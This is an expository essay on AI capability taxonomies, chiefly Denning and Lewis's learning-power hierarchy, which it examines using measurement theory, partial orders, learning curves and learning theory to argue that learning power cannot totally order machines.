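# Taxonomies of AI capability levels: what they rank, how they are tested, and whether learning power is a sound basis

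## What it means to sort AI systems into levels

An AI capability level is a rank in an ordered classification of AI systems, with a rule for which systems belong there. Researchers, companies and public bodies have proposed many such classifications. OpenAI's has five levels, from chatbots to AI that does the work of a whole organization. *An AI Learning Hierarchy*, by the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis in Communications of the ACM, has eight, from basic automation to conscious machines, which nobody has built. The classifications differ most in their basis, which is the property they rank systems by.

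Forecasters want levels because a prediction needs a fixed target. Two people who give different dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most cognitive tasks) may only be defining the term differently, and some people avoid it for that reason, according to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety. Companies want to know which of their projects need extra checks. Regulators want levels that can serve as thresholds. Perrier (2025) argues in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that validated measures could support licensing rules for AI, as safety standards do in other industries.

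### Kinds and ranks

Not every list of AI types is a set of levels. AISafety.info explains eleven terms for AI milestones, including AGI, superintelligence, "Turing Test-passing AI" and "uncontrollable AI". Superintelligence is clearly the highest bar, but the other terms can't all be ranked in order below it. An AI with strong hacking skills might be uncontrollable without being an AGI, and an AI smarter than people might still fail the Turing test, because imitating a person can be harder than outperforming one. Only one of the eleven terms, Richard Ngo's "t-AGI", contains its own scale. It ranks systems by how long their tasks would take a human, so a "1-second AGI" ranks below a "1-month AGI".

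Numbering a list does not rank its items. Princeton University's *The 7 levels of AI*, by Warren Powell, numbers techniques: level 2 is statistical estimation, level 3 is image processing, and level 4 is generative AI such as large language models. Level 7 used to be creativity and judgment, but Powell has since given it to systems that combine language models with optimization.

*The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) reviews classifications that organizations use to decide which AI systems need oversight. These classifications sort uses by risk rather than systems by capability, but the logic is the same. A ladder has one dimension. The German Data Ethics Commission's ladder has five rungs, set by how likely and how severe the harm from an application would be. Applications on the first rung need no special measures, those on the third can require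 approval before use, and those on the fifth are completely or partially banned. A matrix has several dimensions. The OECD's framework describes a system by its context, data, model and output, and divides each of these further. Many of the resulting categories are unranked. Structured data, for example, does not rank above unstructured data.

Mökander and colleagues point out that a ladder is a matrix with one dimension. Turning a matrix into a ladder therefore means dropping or merging dimensions, which loses information. For instance, a hospital is a critical setting, but the software that records its administrators' hours may not be critical, and a ladder based only on sector would put it at the wrong level. In return, a ladder is simpler and goes out of date more slowly, since a matrix full of technical categories needs revision whenever the technology changes.

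### What goes on the scale

Some schemes sort machines partly by how they got their abilities. In the oldest method, people write rules and the machine applies them. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way, searching vast numbers of future positions.

In machine learning, by contrast, a program adjusts itself in response to data. Most current systems are artificial neural networks, and training changes their weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. There are several ways to do it:

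- In supervised learning, a trainer supplies inputs paired with the right outputs, such as photographs with names, and an algorithm changes the weights to reduce the errors.
- In unsupervised learning there are no right answers, and the program looks for patterns. Denning and Lewis's example, in American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019), is AutoClass, a NASA program that grouped 5,425 telescope observations into classes.
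- In reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives a reward when things go well, and adjusts to earn more of it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with wins as the reward.
- Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. The network adjusts its weights to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, so the text supplies its own right answers. To write, the model produces a likely next word, adds it to what is already there, and repeats.

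Developers combine these methods. They typically pretrain a chatbot, then train it further, partly with reinforcement learning, to make its answers more satisfying to people.

The model is the trained network on its own. People use a system, which consists of the model, its settings, and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act. Even a change of settings can change rankings. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of scoring methods, lists the same models at several effort settings. On a widely used index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 at maximum effort and 62.5 at high effort. Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort scored 63.1, between the two. A level awarded to "the model" therefore doesn't specify which configuration earned it.

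AI systems can be ranked by several main properties. Some schemes use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. Denning and Lewis use learning power, or what a machine can learn to do in a reasonable time that another machine cannot. A related measure, skill-acquisition efficiency, is how much new skill a system gains relative to the built-in knowledge and experience it is given. Google DeepMind's levels combine generality (the range of tasks a system can do) with performance (how well it does them compared with people). Other researchers score each ability on its own scale and keep the scores separate, as a capability profile. Others rank systems by what work they can take over, how independently they can operate or how much damage they could do.

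### Total and partial orders

A chosen basis may not put AI systems in order. Perrier describes measurement as a mapping from AI systems to numbers that preserves the relation "is at least as capable as", written a ≽ b. A scale is then a function f for which f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ≽ b. Any two numbers can be compared, so such a scale can exist only if any two systems can be compared too, with a ≽ b or b ≽ a. The relation must also be transitive, so that if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c. An order that covers every pair is total, even if systems on the same level tie. If some pairs cannot be ranked either way, the order is partial.

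Suppose we rank a thermostat, a chess engine and a language model on two tasks, playing chess and writing a letter, and "at least as capable" means at least as good at every task. The thermostat can do neither, so it ranks below the other two. The engine plays better chess than the language model but cannot write a letter, so neither of them ranks above the other. An order like this, which can leave some pairs unranked, is called a partial order. If we add a third task, keeping a room at 20 degrees, the thermostat does it better than the other two, so no two of the three can be ranked.

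There are ways to force a total order on the language model, the chess engine and the thermostat. Ranking them by training compute puts the language model first and ties the other two at zero, even though the rule-based chess engine can beat a world champion and the thermostat only controls heating. Alternatively, someone could give the language model a harness with access to the chess engine and the heating controls. The resulting system can match the others at all three tasks without any change to the model's weights.

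Real test results have the same structure. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), on how to profile language models for particular uses, proves that dominance is a partial order, and that any finite group of models includes at least one, and possibly many, that no other dominates. Scores can be compared this way only if they come from the same test conditions. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) compare the algorithms that train neural networks. They object that methods aiming at a total order hide cases where one algorithm is better than another by one measure and worse by a different one. They also cite a proof that no method can merge several total orders into one while meeting certain natural conditions.

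A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. *Balance of Benchmarks* compares two such indexes across 603 model configurations and finds that they largely agree, with a rank correlation of 0.970. Kendall's tau, a stricter measure based on comparing pairs, is 0.862, which means that, ignoring ties, the indexes put about 7 in every 100 pairs in opposite order. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, for example, ranks third on one and sixth on the other. Such differences would affect broad levels mainly near the boundaries. The choice of index would matter much more for a rule that named the single most capable system.

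### Why level 4 is not twice level 2

Even with a total order, it is easy to read too much into the numbers. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes four types of scale. A nominal scale uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts. An ordinal scale gives only rank, and Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, which is needed for "twice as much" to mean anything.

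Most AI levels are ordinal at best. Level 4 is above level 2, but it is not twice level 2, and the step from 2 to 3 may be far smaller than the step from 3 to 4. This makes averages unreliable. If one company has systems at levels 2 and 5, and another has two systems at level 3, the first has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. But the numbers 1 to 5 only record an order, and 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 would record it equally well. With those labels, the averages become 7 and 10, and the second company is ahead. Stevens accepted that averaging ranks is often useful in practice, and said the error depends on how unequal the steps are. Usually nobody knows how unequal the steps between AI levels are.

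Levels can have equal steps. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) sets the level of a test question by the share p of the world's population that would answer it correctly, using the formula L = −log_B(p). If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten would get right is at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3, so with each step up, a tenth as many people would answer correctly. Finding p is hard because no test has sampled the whole world. The researchers use a language model to extrapolate from the groups who did take the tests, so how equal the steps really are depends on how accurate those estimates are.

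### The driving levels

AI levels are usually modeled on those for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving automation into six levels. SAE, an engineers' association, issued the first version in 2014, largely adopting an earlier German scheme and adding a level at the top.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
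|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Warns or briefly intervenes, at most | Drives |
| 1. Driver assistance | Controls steering or speed, not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2. Partial automation | Controls steering and speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3. Conditional automation | Drives, within set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4. High automation | Drives and handles its own failures, within set conditions | Can be a passenger |
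| 5. Full automation | Does the same wherever a typical driver could | Can be a passenger |

Other fields have borrowed the idea. *Transparency in Language Generation* (2020), for example, carries the driving levels over to software that writes text.

SAE International calls its driving automation levels "Nominal, Rather than Ordinal" and denies that Level 4 is better or more sophisticated than Level 3. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that can handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. This is because the levels combine who does the driving and under what conditions into a single scale. A level also applies to the feature in use rather than the whole vehicle, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control and Level 4 parking.

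SAE International considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests that would verify a feature's level. The manufacturer instead assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, so a feature designed for Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it encounters a road it cannot handle.

All this is reasonable for a shared vocabulary, which is what the drafters wanted. Forecasting AI progress or licensing AI systems requires more, and three questions apply to any scheme meant for either purpose. What does it rank systems by? Does that basis let us rank every pair of systems? What test would show that a system has reached a given level?

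## Denning and Lewis's hierarchy of learning power

Peter Denning and Ted Lewis rank machines by what they can learn. Denning is a past president of the ACM, a society for computing professionals, and teaches at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Lewis was also a professor. Their hierarchy grew out of a question about trust. In *Learning Machine Learning* (2018), they asked how anyone could rely on a neural network for medical diagnosis or for spotting terrorists in a crowd, since it would meet inputs unlike any in its training data. They answered that nobody could predict how it would respond. It has too many weights to interpret, so people could only experiment with it and build trust slowly.

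A year later they published the hierarchy in American Scientist, with levels numbered from 0 to 6. The December 2024 version in Communications of the ACM runs from 0 to 7.

### What the ranking is for

Denning and Lewis wanted to classify AI without defining intelligence. They point out that intelligence has no scientific definition and that the everyday one keeps changing, because people stop calling a machine intelligent once they understand how it does something clever. They also wanted to avoid comparing machines with people. We associate intelligence with quick thinking, for example, but a supercomputer that runs a billion times faster than a person is not intelligent. Asking whether a machine can learn a particular task avoids both problems.

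For similar reasons, Denning and Lewis don't rank by computing power. Deep Blue owed its win over Kasparov largely to speed, but they put it at level 1 because people had written its rules.

They also reject the more common practice of sorting AI by field, such as speech, games or healthcare, because it is less helpful for deciding when to trust a machine. For example, the early program Mycin diagnosed blood infections by applying rules drawn from doctors' knowledge, and could go wrong if a rule was missing. A neural network that reads scans can go wrong when a new scan differs slightly from the ones it learned from. Both are medical AI, but someone deciding whether to rely on them would need to check different things.

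### The levels in 2019 and 2024

The table gives each level's category and mechanism in both versions, with Denning and Lewis's examples in parentheses.

| Level | 2019 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automation: runs a process, using feedback to keep it steady (a thermostat) | Basic automation: the same (an FM radio) |
| 1 | Rule-based systems: draw conclusions from programmed rules (Deep Blue, XCON) | Rule-based systems: the same (Deep Blue, Mycin, XCON) |
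| 2 | Supervised learning: stores the right outputs for a trainer's examples (putting names to faces) | Supervised learning: the same (face recognition) |
| 3 | Unsupervised learning: improves without an outside trainer (AutoClass, AlphaGo, AlphaZero) | Unsupervised learning: the same (AutoClass) |
| 4 | Multiagent interactions: many agents solve a problem together (HEARSAY, a speech recognizer) | Generative AI: repeatedly adds a likely next word (ChatGPT) |
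| 5 | Creative AI: creates without help from a team (none exists) | Reinforcement learning: plays games against itself and reinforces winning moves (AlphaZero) |
| 6 | Aspirational AI: thinks, understands, is conscious (none exists) | Human-machine interaction: combines human judgment with machine computation (chess players teamed with programs) |
| 7 | No such level | Aspirational AI: the same as level 6 in 2019 (none exists) |

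Level 0 is a baseline for machines that do not learn. An FM radio locks on to a station but never learns to recognize a new frequency, because its feedback cannot change what it does. At level 3, AutoClass found nearly the same classes on its own as astronomers had, and the one exception counted as a discovery.

A machine's level suggests what could go wrong with it, but a higher level does not mean a more trustworthy machine. Rule-based systems lack any knowledge their experts could not put into words. XCON, which configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation's customers, was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year by 1986, but early medical systems made mistakes that no doctor would. Supervised networks are fragile. A few strips of masking tape on a stop sign can make a network label it a speed limit sign. Language models write fluently but make things up. Self-play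 requires exact rules and a clear winner, so Denning and Lewis thought it might extend to war games but not to social life, where a machine would have to work out the rules by watching.

Denning applied similar reasoning in a 2025 column, *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, though without using the hierarchy. Engineers trust a machine within a safe operating range. Chipmakers, for instance, measure how errors increase with clock speed and warn buyers not to run the chip too fast. Denning argues that a neural network can have a safe range too, if the function it learns is continuous and bounded. "Continuous" means a small change in input makes only a small change in output, and "bounded" means values stay within fixed limits. The network's error on any input within the limits is then at most some number E, which shrinks as the network and its training set grow.

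Matching names to photographs is not continuous, because changing a few pixels can change the name. Language is not continuous either, and a language model feeds each word it produces back into its input, which can compound an error. Denning concludes that nobody has found a safe operating range for language models. On this view, a level 2 network that models a smooth physical process can deserve more trust than a level 4 chatbot.

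However, Denning overstates the guarantee. The theorem behind it proves that a network with small errors exists, but not that training will find it, so engineers would still have to test the network they trained.

### Three wordings of the definition

Denning and Lewis have defined the basis of their hierarchy three times. The second definition is in their reply to a reader's letter; American Scientist published both as *Hierarchy of Learning* (Perkins, Denning and Lewis, 2020).

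- In 2019, what separates the levels is that "machines at a lower level cannot learn functions that higher-level machines can."
- In 2020, a higher-level machine can learn "functions that no lower-level machine can learn."
- In 2024, one machine has more learning power than a second if there are tasks that the first can learn "in a reasonable time" and the second cannot.

A function here is a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as from photographs to names. "Task" is a looser term that more easily covers activities such as winning at Go or holding a conversation.

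The 2020 wording is stricter than the 2024 one. Under the 2024 wording, one machine has more learning power than another if it can learn at least one task that the other cannot. Under the 2020 wording, it must be able to learn a task that no machine on any lower level can learn.

Suppose machine A can learn both to label photographs and to forecast sales, machine B can learn only to label photographs, and machine C only to forecast sales. Under the 2024 wording, A has more learning power than B because it can also learn to forecast sales, and more than C because it can also learn to label photographs. Under the 2020 wording, A cannot be on a higher level than both, because B or C can learn each task that A can. The 2019 wording could be read either way.

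The 2024 wording also compares individual machines, whereas the earlier versions compare levels. Denning and Lewis group machines into eight levels by mechanism, on the grounds that "learning power comes from structure." The hierarchy therefore also depends on the claim that each mechanism brings more learning power than the one below it.

Denning and Lewis added the time limit in 2024. In that version they recognize two basic ways for a machine to learn. It can adapt itself to examples and experience, or a designer can program it with rules. Counting programming as learning explains how a rule-based system can have more learning power than a thermostat. Without a time limit, though, it would also mean that a level 1 machine could "learn" anything a trained network can. The network only carries out a long series of arithmetic steps, and a designer with unlimited time could write those steps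 out as rules. In practice, no designer could do this for a large network in a reasonable time.

Denning and Lewis do not specify what counts as reasonable. Their examples range from the four hours AlphaZero took to master chess to the several months GPT-4 took to train. Although they called the grouping "scientifically quantifiable" in 2019, neither article proposes a way to measure learning power. In practice, they place a machine in the hierarchy by how it was built. This is an advantage over schemes that need an elaborate test for every level, provided the mechanisms differ in learning power as Denning and Lewis claim.

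### Perkins's objections

A. Louise Perkins, the reader who wrote to American Scientist, found the hierarchy admirable as a first step but could not find "a clear partition" in it, which would put every machine in exactly one level. Perkins suggested that an analog machine at level 0 might be able to run any rule-based system, in which case levels 0 and 1 would differ only in hardware. Perkins also did not see why multiagent interaction deserved its own level, since a machine on any lower level could take input from several agents.

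The top of the 2019 hierarchy confused Perkins most. Levels 1 to 3 describe methods, while "creative" and "aspirational" describe goals. If an unsupervised program learned enough to become creative, its way of learning would be the same as before, so it is unclear why it should move up to level 5.

In their reply, Denning and Lewis accepted that the levels overlap, writing that an unsupervised learning machine can also learn under supervision. The levels therefore don't sort machines into separate groups, but they can still rank them if machines at each level can learn everything that those below can, and something more. We could then place a machine by the highest level it reaches, as we describe people's education by their highest degree. The example of unsupervised learning fits this condition, but none of the three definitions requires higher-level machines to keep all the abilities of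 lower ones.

They answered the point about goals less fully. They said Levels 5 and 6 were "a little different" because no such machines existed and nobody knew whether anyone could build them. That is a reason to separate those levels from the rest, but it does not identify a learning method for either. They did not address the question about multiagent interaction.

Perkins also asked whether researchers had studied networks' weights enough to call them inscrutable, and whether it was helpful to assume that further work could not make them understandable. Denning and Lewis replied only that explaining such errors was "currently" beyond researchers. That matters for a hierarchy meant to help with trust, because researchers may later learn to explain the errors without any machine changing its level.

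### What moved

By 2024 Denning and Lewis had changed the hierarchy in ways that dealt with some of these objections, though they did not present the changes as a response.

The 2024 hierarchy no longer has a level called creative AI. In 2019 Denning and Lewis had considered several candidates for that level, including genetic algorithms, which score random strings of instructions, combine the best ones and repeat. The US Navy had used one for a robot that could find its way through a minefield. But Denning and Lewis saw creativity as a deeply social process and doubted that a machine could achieve it alone. After ChatGPT appeared, Denning called it "a major step forward in creative artificial intelligence" in *Can Generative AI Bots Be Trusted?*, a column from June 2023, and put creative AI at level 4 of a revised hierarchy. The 2024 version renamed level 4 generative AI and mentioned only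 in passing the controversy over whether such machines are creative. The new name describes a method rather than a goal, as Perkins had asked.

Self-play moved up the hierarchy between 2019 and 2024. In 2018, Lewis and Denning had called it a development of "singular significance" because machines could learn from each other without any training data. In 2019 they counted it as unsupervised learning, at level 3. Reinforcement learning still shared that level in the 2023 column, but in 2024 it got its own, level 5, above generative AI. AlphaZero therefore rose two levels, although its abilities had not changed. Denning and Lewis say that reinforcement learning is special because it avoids the need for massive training data, but they don't explain why this puts it above language models.

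The 2024 version of the hierarchy made multiagent interaction part of human-machine interaction. The 2019 version's example of multiagent interaction was HEARSAY, a system from the 1970s. In HEARSAY and similar systems, many programs read and updated a shared store of knowledge until they converged on an answer. Denning and Lewis already thought in 2019 that machine-only teams had produced nothing close to human intelligence, while teams that included people had done much better. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov invented a form of chess in which each player is a person with a computer, and good teams of this kind soon beat the best machines. The 2024 version places these teams at level 6, along with Marvin Minsky's idea of a "society" of thousands or millions of narrow agents.

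The 2023 column has a more recent example. The writer Vauhini Vara, struggling with an essay about her sister's death, gave her draft to an early version of GPT, read the model's continuation, wrote more herself, and repeated this through nine versions. Denning thought she had mostly ignored the model's text, which read like a romance novel, and that it had helped by provoking her. He counted this kind of work as human-machine interaction because neither could have done it alone. The level therefore applies to Vara and the model together, and the same model without her would rank lower.

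Denning has also changed his mind about what the hierarchy can predict. In 2024 he and Lewis wrote that it "can be seen as a progress model", with machines approaching AGI as they gain learning power. In *Three AI Futures*, from September 2025, he observed that the most powerful machines now combine generative AI with reinforcement learning. He saw little evidence that they were anywhere close to AGI, and concluded that such hierarchies give "no useful insight" into progress toward the singularity, the point at which superintelligent machines would replace people or merge with them. According to Taylor & Francis' *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he argues in his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake* that machines cannot acquire knowledge that people cannot put into words. Even if the hierarchy cannot predict progress, it could still be useful for sorting machines.

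### Powell's seven levels

Warren Powell's list for Princeton University, revised in March 2026, also ranks AI mainly by method and starts with rules that people write. Powell treats levels 2 to 4 as supervised learning, with language models at level 4. Level 5 is optimization without uncertainty, such as finding the best schedule for an airline. At level 6, a program makes a series of decisions as new information arrives, as in landing a rocket. Powell puts reinforcement learning at this level, so both hierarchies place it above language models.

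The reasons differ, though. Powell separates levels 2, 3 and 4 because the networks get much bigger and the problems get harder, from estimating demand to identifying images to producing text. Denning and Lewis would probably object that this is partly a ranking by field of application. Levels 5 and 6 come next because they work differently. Instead of a training set, they need an explicit model of the problem and a measure of success, which an algorithm uses to search for the best decision or the best method of deciding.

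Powell has also dropped the aspirational level that Denning and Lewis keep. In the September 2024 version for Princeton University, Powell called it "Science fiction", and Powell still considers creativity and judgment beyond computers. Level 7 now covers combined systems, in which language models gather data for optimization programs and explain the results to people.

The two hierarchies differ most clearly on chess. Powell credits level 6 methods with producing the chess programs that outperform experts, which would presumably include Deep Blue. Powell classifies machines by the kind of problem they solve, and chess requires a long series of decisions against an opponent whose moves are uncertain. Denning and Lewis put Deep Blue at level 1 because they rank machines by the source of their ability, and Deep Blue's came from its programmers.

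## Whether learning power puts machines in order

Powell disagrees with Denning and Lewis about Deep Blue because they rank machines by different properties. Denning and Lewis use learning power, but under their latest definition it can't rank machines at all, as an example with three imaginary machines shows.

### Two machines that outrank each other

L(M) is the set of tasks that a machine M can learn within a fixed amount of time and data. Denning and Lewis's 2024 article in Communications of the ACM ranks one machine above another if the first can learn "some tasks that the other cannot". So A outranks B if L(A) contains at least one task that is not in L(B).

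Now take three tasks, a, b and c, and three machines:

- X can learn a and b, so L(X) = {a, b}.
- Y can learn b and c, so L(Y) = {b, c}.
- Z can learn all three, so L(Z) = {a, b, c}.

Z outranks X because of c and outranks Y because of a, and neither outranks Z. But X outranks Y because it can learn a, and Y outranks X because it can learn c. A ranking can't place two machines above each other. The relation is also not transitive. If it were, X would outrank itself, since X outranks Y and Y outranks X.

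AutoClass and AlphaZero are real machines that behave like X and Y. By the 2024 definition, each has more learning power than the other. AutoClass could sort telescope observations into classes, which AlphaZero could not have done because its method needs a game with a winner. AlphaZero learned Go, which AutoClass could not learn.

Under a stricter rule, A outranks B only if L(B) lies strictly inside L(A), so that A can learn everything B can and at least one thing more. This repairs the definition, because no two machines can outrank each other and the relation is transitive. Z still outranks X and Y, but X and Y can no longer be ranked against each other, and neither can AutoClass and AlphaZero. Learning power therefore gives only a partial order, which is not enough for a numbered hierarchy because that needs a total order.

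Counting tasks would produce a total order, with Z first at three tasks and X and Y tied at two. But the count depends on how we divide up the tasks. If task a is "playing board games" and we split it into chess and Go, X can learn three tasks and moves ahead of Y, although neither machine has changed.

Mathematicians who study learning already use the term "learning power", and they call one kind of learner more powerful than another if it can learn everything the other can and more. In one standard setting, a learner sees the members of a set of numbers one at a time and guesses a rule for the whole set. After 4, 8 and 12 it might guess the multiples of four, and when 6 turns up it might switch to the even numbers. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right rule. Kötzing and Palenta (2014), in *A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference*, compared nine restrictions on how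 a learner may change its guesses. A "conservative" learner, for example, must keep any guess that still fits the data. They worked out which restrictions reduce learning power more than others, and the result was a partial order, in which some restrictions can't be ranked against each other. Some restrictions didn't reduce what a learner could learn, and some that look different turned out to be equivalent. *The tolerant learning hierarchy for c.e. sets* (2026) compares four standards for what counts as learning a set and proves that no two of them can be ranked. Researchers in this field have to prove that one kind of learning is more powerful than another, because they can't infer it from descriptions of the methods.

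### How the budget changes the ranking

L(M) also depends on the budget, which Denning and Lewis describe only as "a reasonable time". The invented figures below show how accurately two machines might do the same task after training on different numbers of examples.

| Training examples | Simple statistical model | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 87% | 96% |

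Only the simple model can reach 80% accuracy from 100 examples, but only the large network can reach 90%, and it needs far more than 10,000 examples. Which machine can learn the task therefore depends on both the number of examples allowed and the accuracy required.

Real learning curves, which plot performance against the number of training examples, often cross. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes a comparison of logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs, with decision trees, which are more flexible chains of questions. Their curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression better on small samples and the trees better on large ones. Another comparison, between two simple methods, found crossings on 7 of 15 datasets. Some researchers have reported curves that don't cross, including in deep learning (the training of large neural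 networks). The review suggests that some of their datasets were too small to reach the crossing point, but says deep learning may be an exception.

Learning power does not always put machines in a single order. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, compared two neural networks that recognize images. GoogLeNet, the smaller network, did better on small collections of pictures, and ViT did better on a large one. Denning and Lewis would put both networks at level 2 of their taxonomy.

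More data can make a machine worse. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested 28 learning methods on 265 datasets and found that about 14% of the learning curves were significantly irregular, meaning that the error rate rose at some point or the curve didn't show the usual diminishing returns. The share was 1.5% for decision trees and 27.9% for a basic type of neural network. On some curves the error rate fell, then rose and did not come back down. Such a machine could learn a task on a small budget and fail to learn it on a larger one, so L(M) can lose tasks as the budget grows. The datasets were tables rather than text, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

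What counts toward the budget also matters. Denning and Lewis say that reinforcement learning avoids the need for massive training data. That is true if "data" means examples that people supply, because AlphaZero needed none. But such machines play millions or billions of games against themselves, so AlphaZero needs an enormous amount of data if every game counts as an example.

Limiting time instead would make L(M) depend on the speed of the hardware. AlphaZero took hours to master chess and 13 days to master Go, so with a limit of one week it could learn chess but not Go. GPT-4 took months to train, so it would not have learned anything. Faster computers would shorten all these times and move tasks into L(M) without changing how the machine learns. Denning and Lewis insist that their hierarchy does not rank by computing power, but with a time limit it would partly do so unless every machine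 used the same hardware.

We could avoid choosing a budget by ranking A above B only if A is ahead at every budget. But then we couldn't rank two machines against each other if their curves cross.

### Learning from limited data

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave an exact definition of learning from limited data, now known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Suppose a machine learns to detect spam by choosing from a fixed set of candidate rules after seeing some labeled emails. These examples are drawn at random from the same stream as the emails it will classify later. "Approximately correct" means that the chosen rule misclassifies at most a fraction ε of later emails. "Probably" means that the machine chooses such a rule with probability at least 1 − δ, since an unlucky sample can lead any learner to a bad rule.

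A set of rules is PAC-learnable if some procedure can achieve this for every ε and δ above zero, given enough examples, whichever rule in the set is right and whatever the mix of emails. Valiant also required that the procedure's running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which is one way to make "a reasonable time" precise.

If the right rule is one of N candidates, the machine can pick any candidate that fits all the examples. It then needs at most (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε examples. With a million candidates, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the limit is about 370 examples. With a trillion candidates it is about 645, so a million times as many candidates require fewer than twice as many examples.

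Goldblum and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the choice between whole learning methods. Suppose a program tries 100 million models on 20,000 test examples and keeps the best. They calculate that, with more than 99% probability, that model's error rate on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result, though their formula gives about 2.4. A program can therefore choose a suitable learner for each problem with little risk of picking one that scored well only by luck.

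They also combined GoogLeNet and ViT into one learner, which relies on GoogLeNet unless ViT fits the training data better. It did well on both small and large collections. In the earlier example's terms, they built Z from X and Y. Someone who can't rank two machines can often build a third that outranks both, but the third has to train both, and a tight budget may not allow that.

Many sets of rules are infinite, so counting the rules doesn't help. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is instead the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that answer "yes" to every number above some cut-off can label a single number either way. But they can't answer "yes" to 3 and "no" to 5, and every other pair has the same problem, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that answer "yes" only between two cut-offs can label two numbers in all four ways, but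 can't label three numbers in increasing order "yes, no, yes", so their VC dimension is 2. Leaving aside the speed requirement, a set of yes-or-no rules is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to that dimension.

The VC dimension is a number that measures a machine's flexibility, so ranking machines by it would not necessarily rank them by how much they can learn. A machine with a higher VC dimension can fit more patterns, so it may need more examples to find the right one and may learn fewer tasks from a fixed number of examples. The theory also describes the worst case. Goldblum and colleagues point out that networks with more weights than training examples often do well on new data, contrary to what older theories of this kind led people to expect.

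### No best learner

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any ranking of learners. Suppose each item in a collection is labeled 0 or 1, and a machine has been given all but two of the labels. The missing labels could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. Whatever the machine predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in one. If the four cases are equally likely, it averages 50%, the same as tossing a coin. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner averages 50% on unseen items across all possible yes-or-no problems, so by that measure no machine has more learning power than any other.

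*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) traces the no-free-lunch result to the assumption that all labelings are equally likely. Under that assumption, the training data give no evidence about the labels of other examples. Goldblum and colleagues show that real data are much more regular, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Hardly any random strings have a program much shorter than themselves, but the labels in real datasets usually do.

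Neural networks favor regular patterns too, even outside the field they were designed for. Researchers turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel for each entry. A small network designed for photographs learned to make good predictions from these images, even though neighboring pixels were unrelated. So some machines are better learners than others on the problems people care about, but a ranking of them holds only for those problems and should specify them.

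Other no-free-lunch results don't depend on averages. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) studies machines that see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each digit before it appears. A machine learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. For example, a machine that always predicts 1 learns every sequence that ends in unbroken 1s. Every machine has an "evil twin" that always makes the opposite prediction. The two are like X and Y, except that no sequence is learnable by both. Belot puts no limit on time or data, so a larger budget would not help to rank them.

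Belot also quotes a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine". We can defeat a machine T by always showing it the digit it did not predict. The resulting sequence follows a definite rule, but T gets every digit wrong. We can then build a machine T′ that learns this sequence and everything T can learn. T′ starts by copying T's predictions, switches to predicting the sequence that defeats T after a mistake, and switches back after another, continuing to alternate with each mistake. It ends up staying with whichever of the two is right in the long run.

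T′ outranks T even under the strict rule that L(T) must lie inside L(T′). But T′ cannot learn some other sequence, and a further machine can learn that one. So there are endless series of learning machines, each outranking the one before. T′ also outranks T just by adding one memorized pattern. Denning and Lewis hold that "learning power comes from structure", but a machine can gain some learning power without learning in a new way.

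### What a network could represent

In describing level 2, Denning and Lewis write that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, provided it trains on enough examples. This claim goes beyond the universal approximation theorem, which underlies Denning's safe operating ranges and guarantees only that such a network exists. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that the theorem does not prove that training on finite data will ever find that network's weights.

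*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) shows that sometimes a good network provably exists but no algorithm, including any training method, can compute it, even approximately. Standard training learns from sample points, and *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) gives a limit on how fast any such method can reduce its error, even for functions that networks can approximate well. If the largest error shrinks in proportion to n^(−β) as the number of samples n grows, then β can be at most 1/d in the worst case, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the largest error could take about 1,000 times as many samples.

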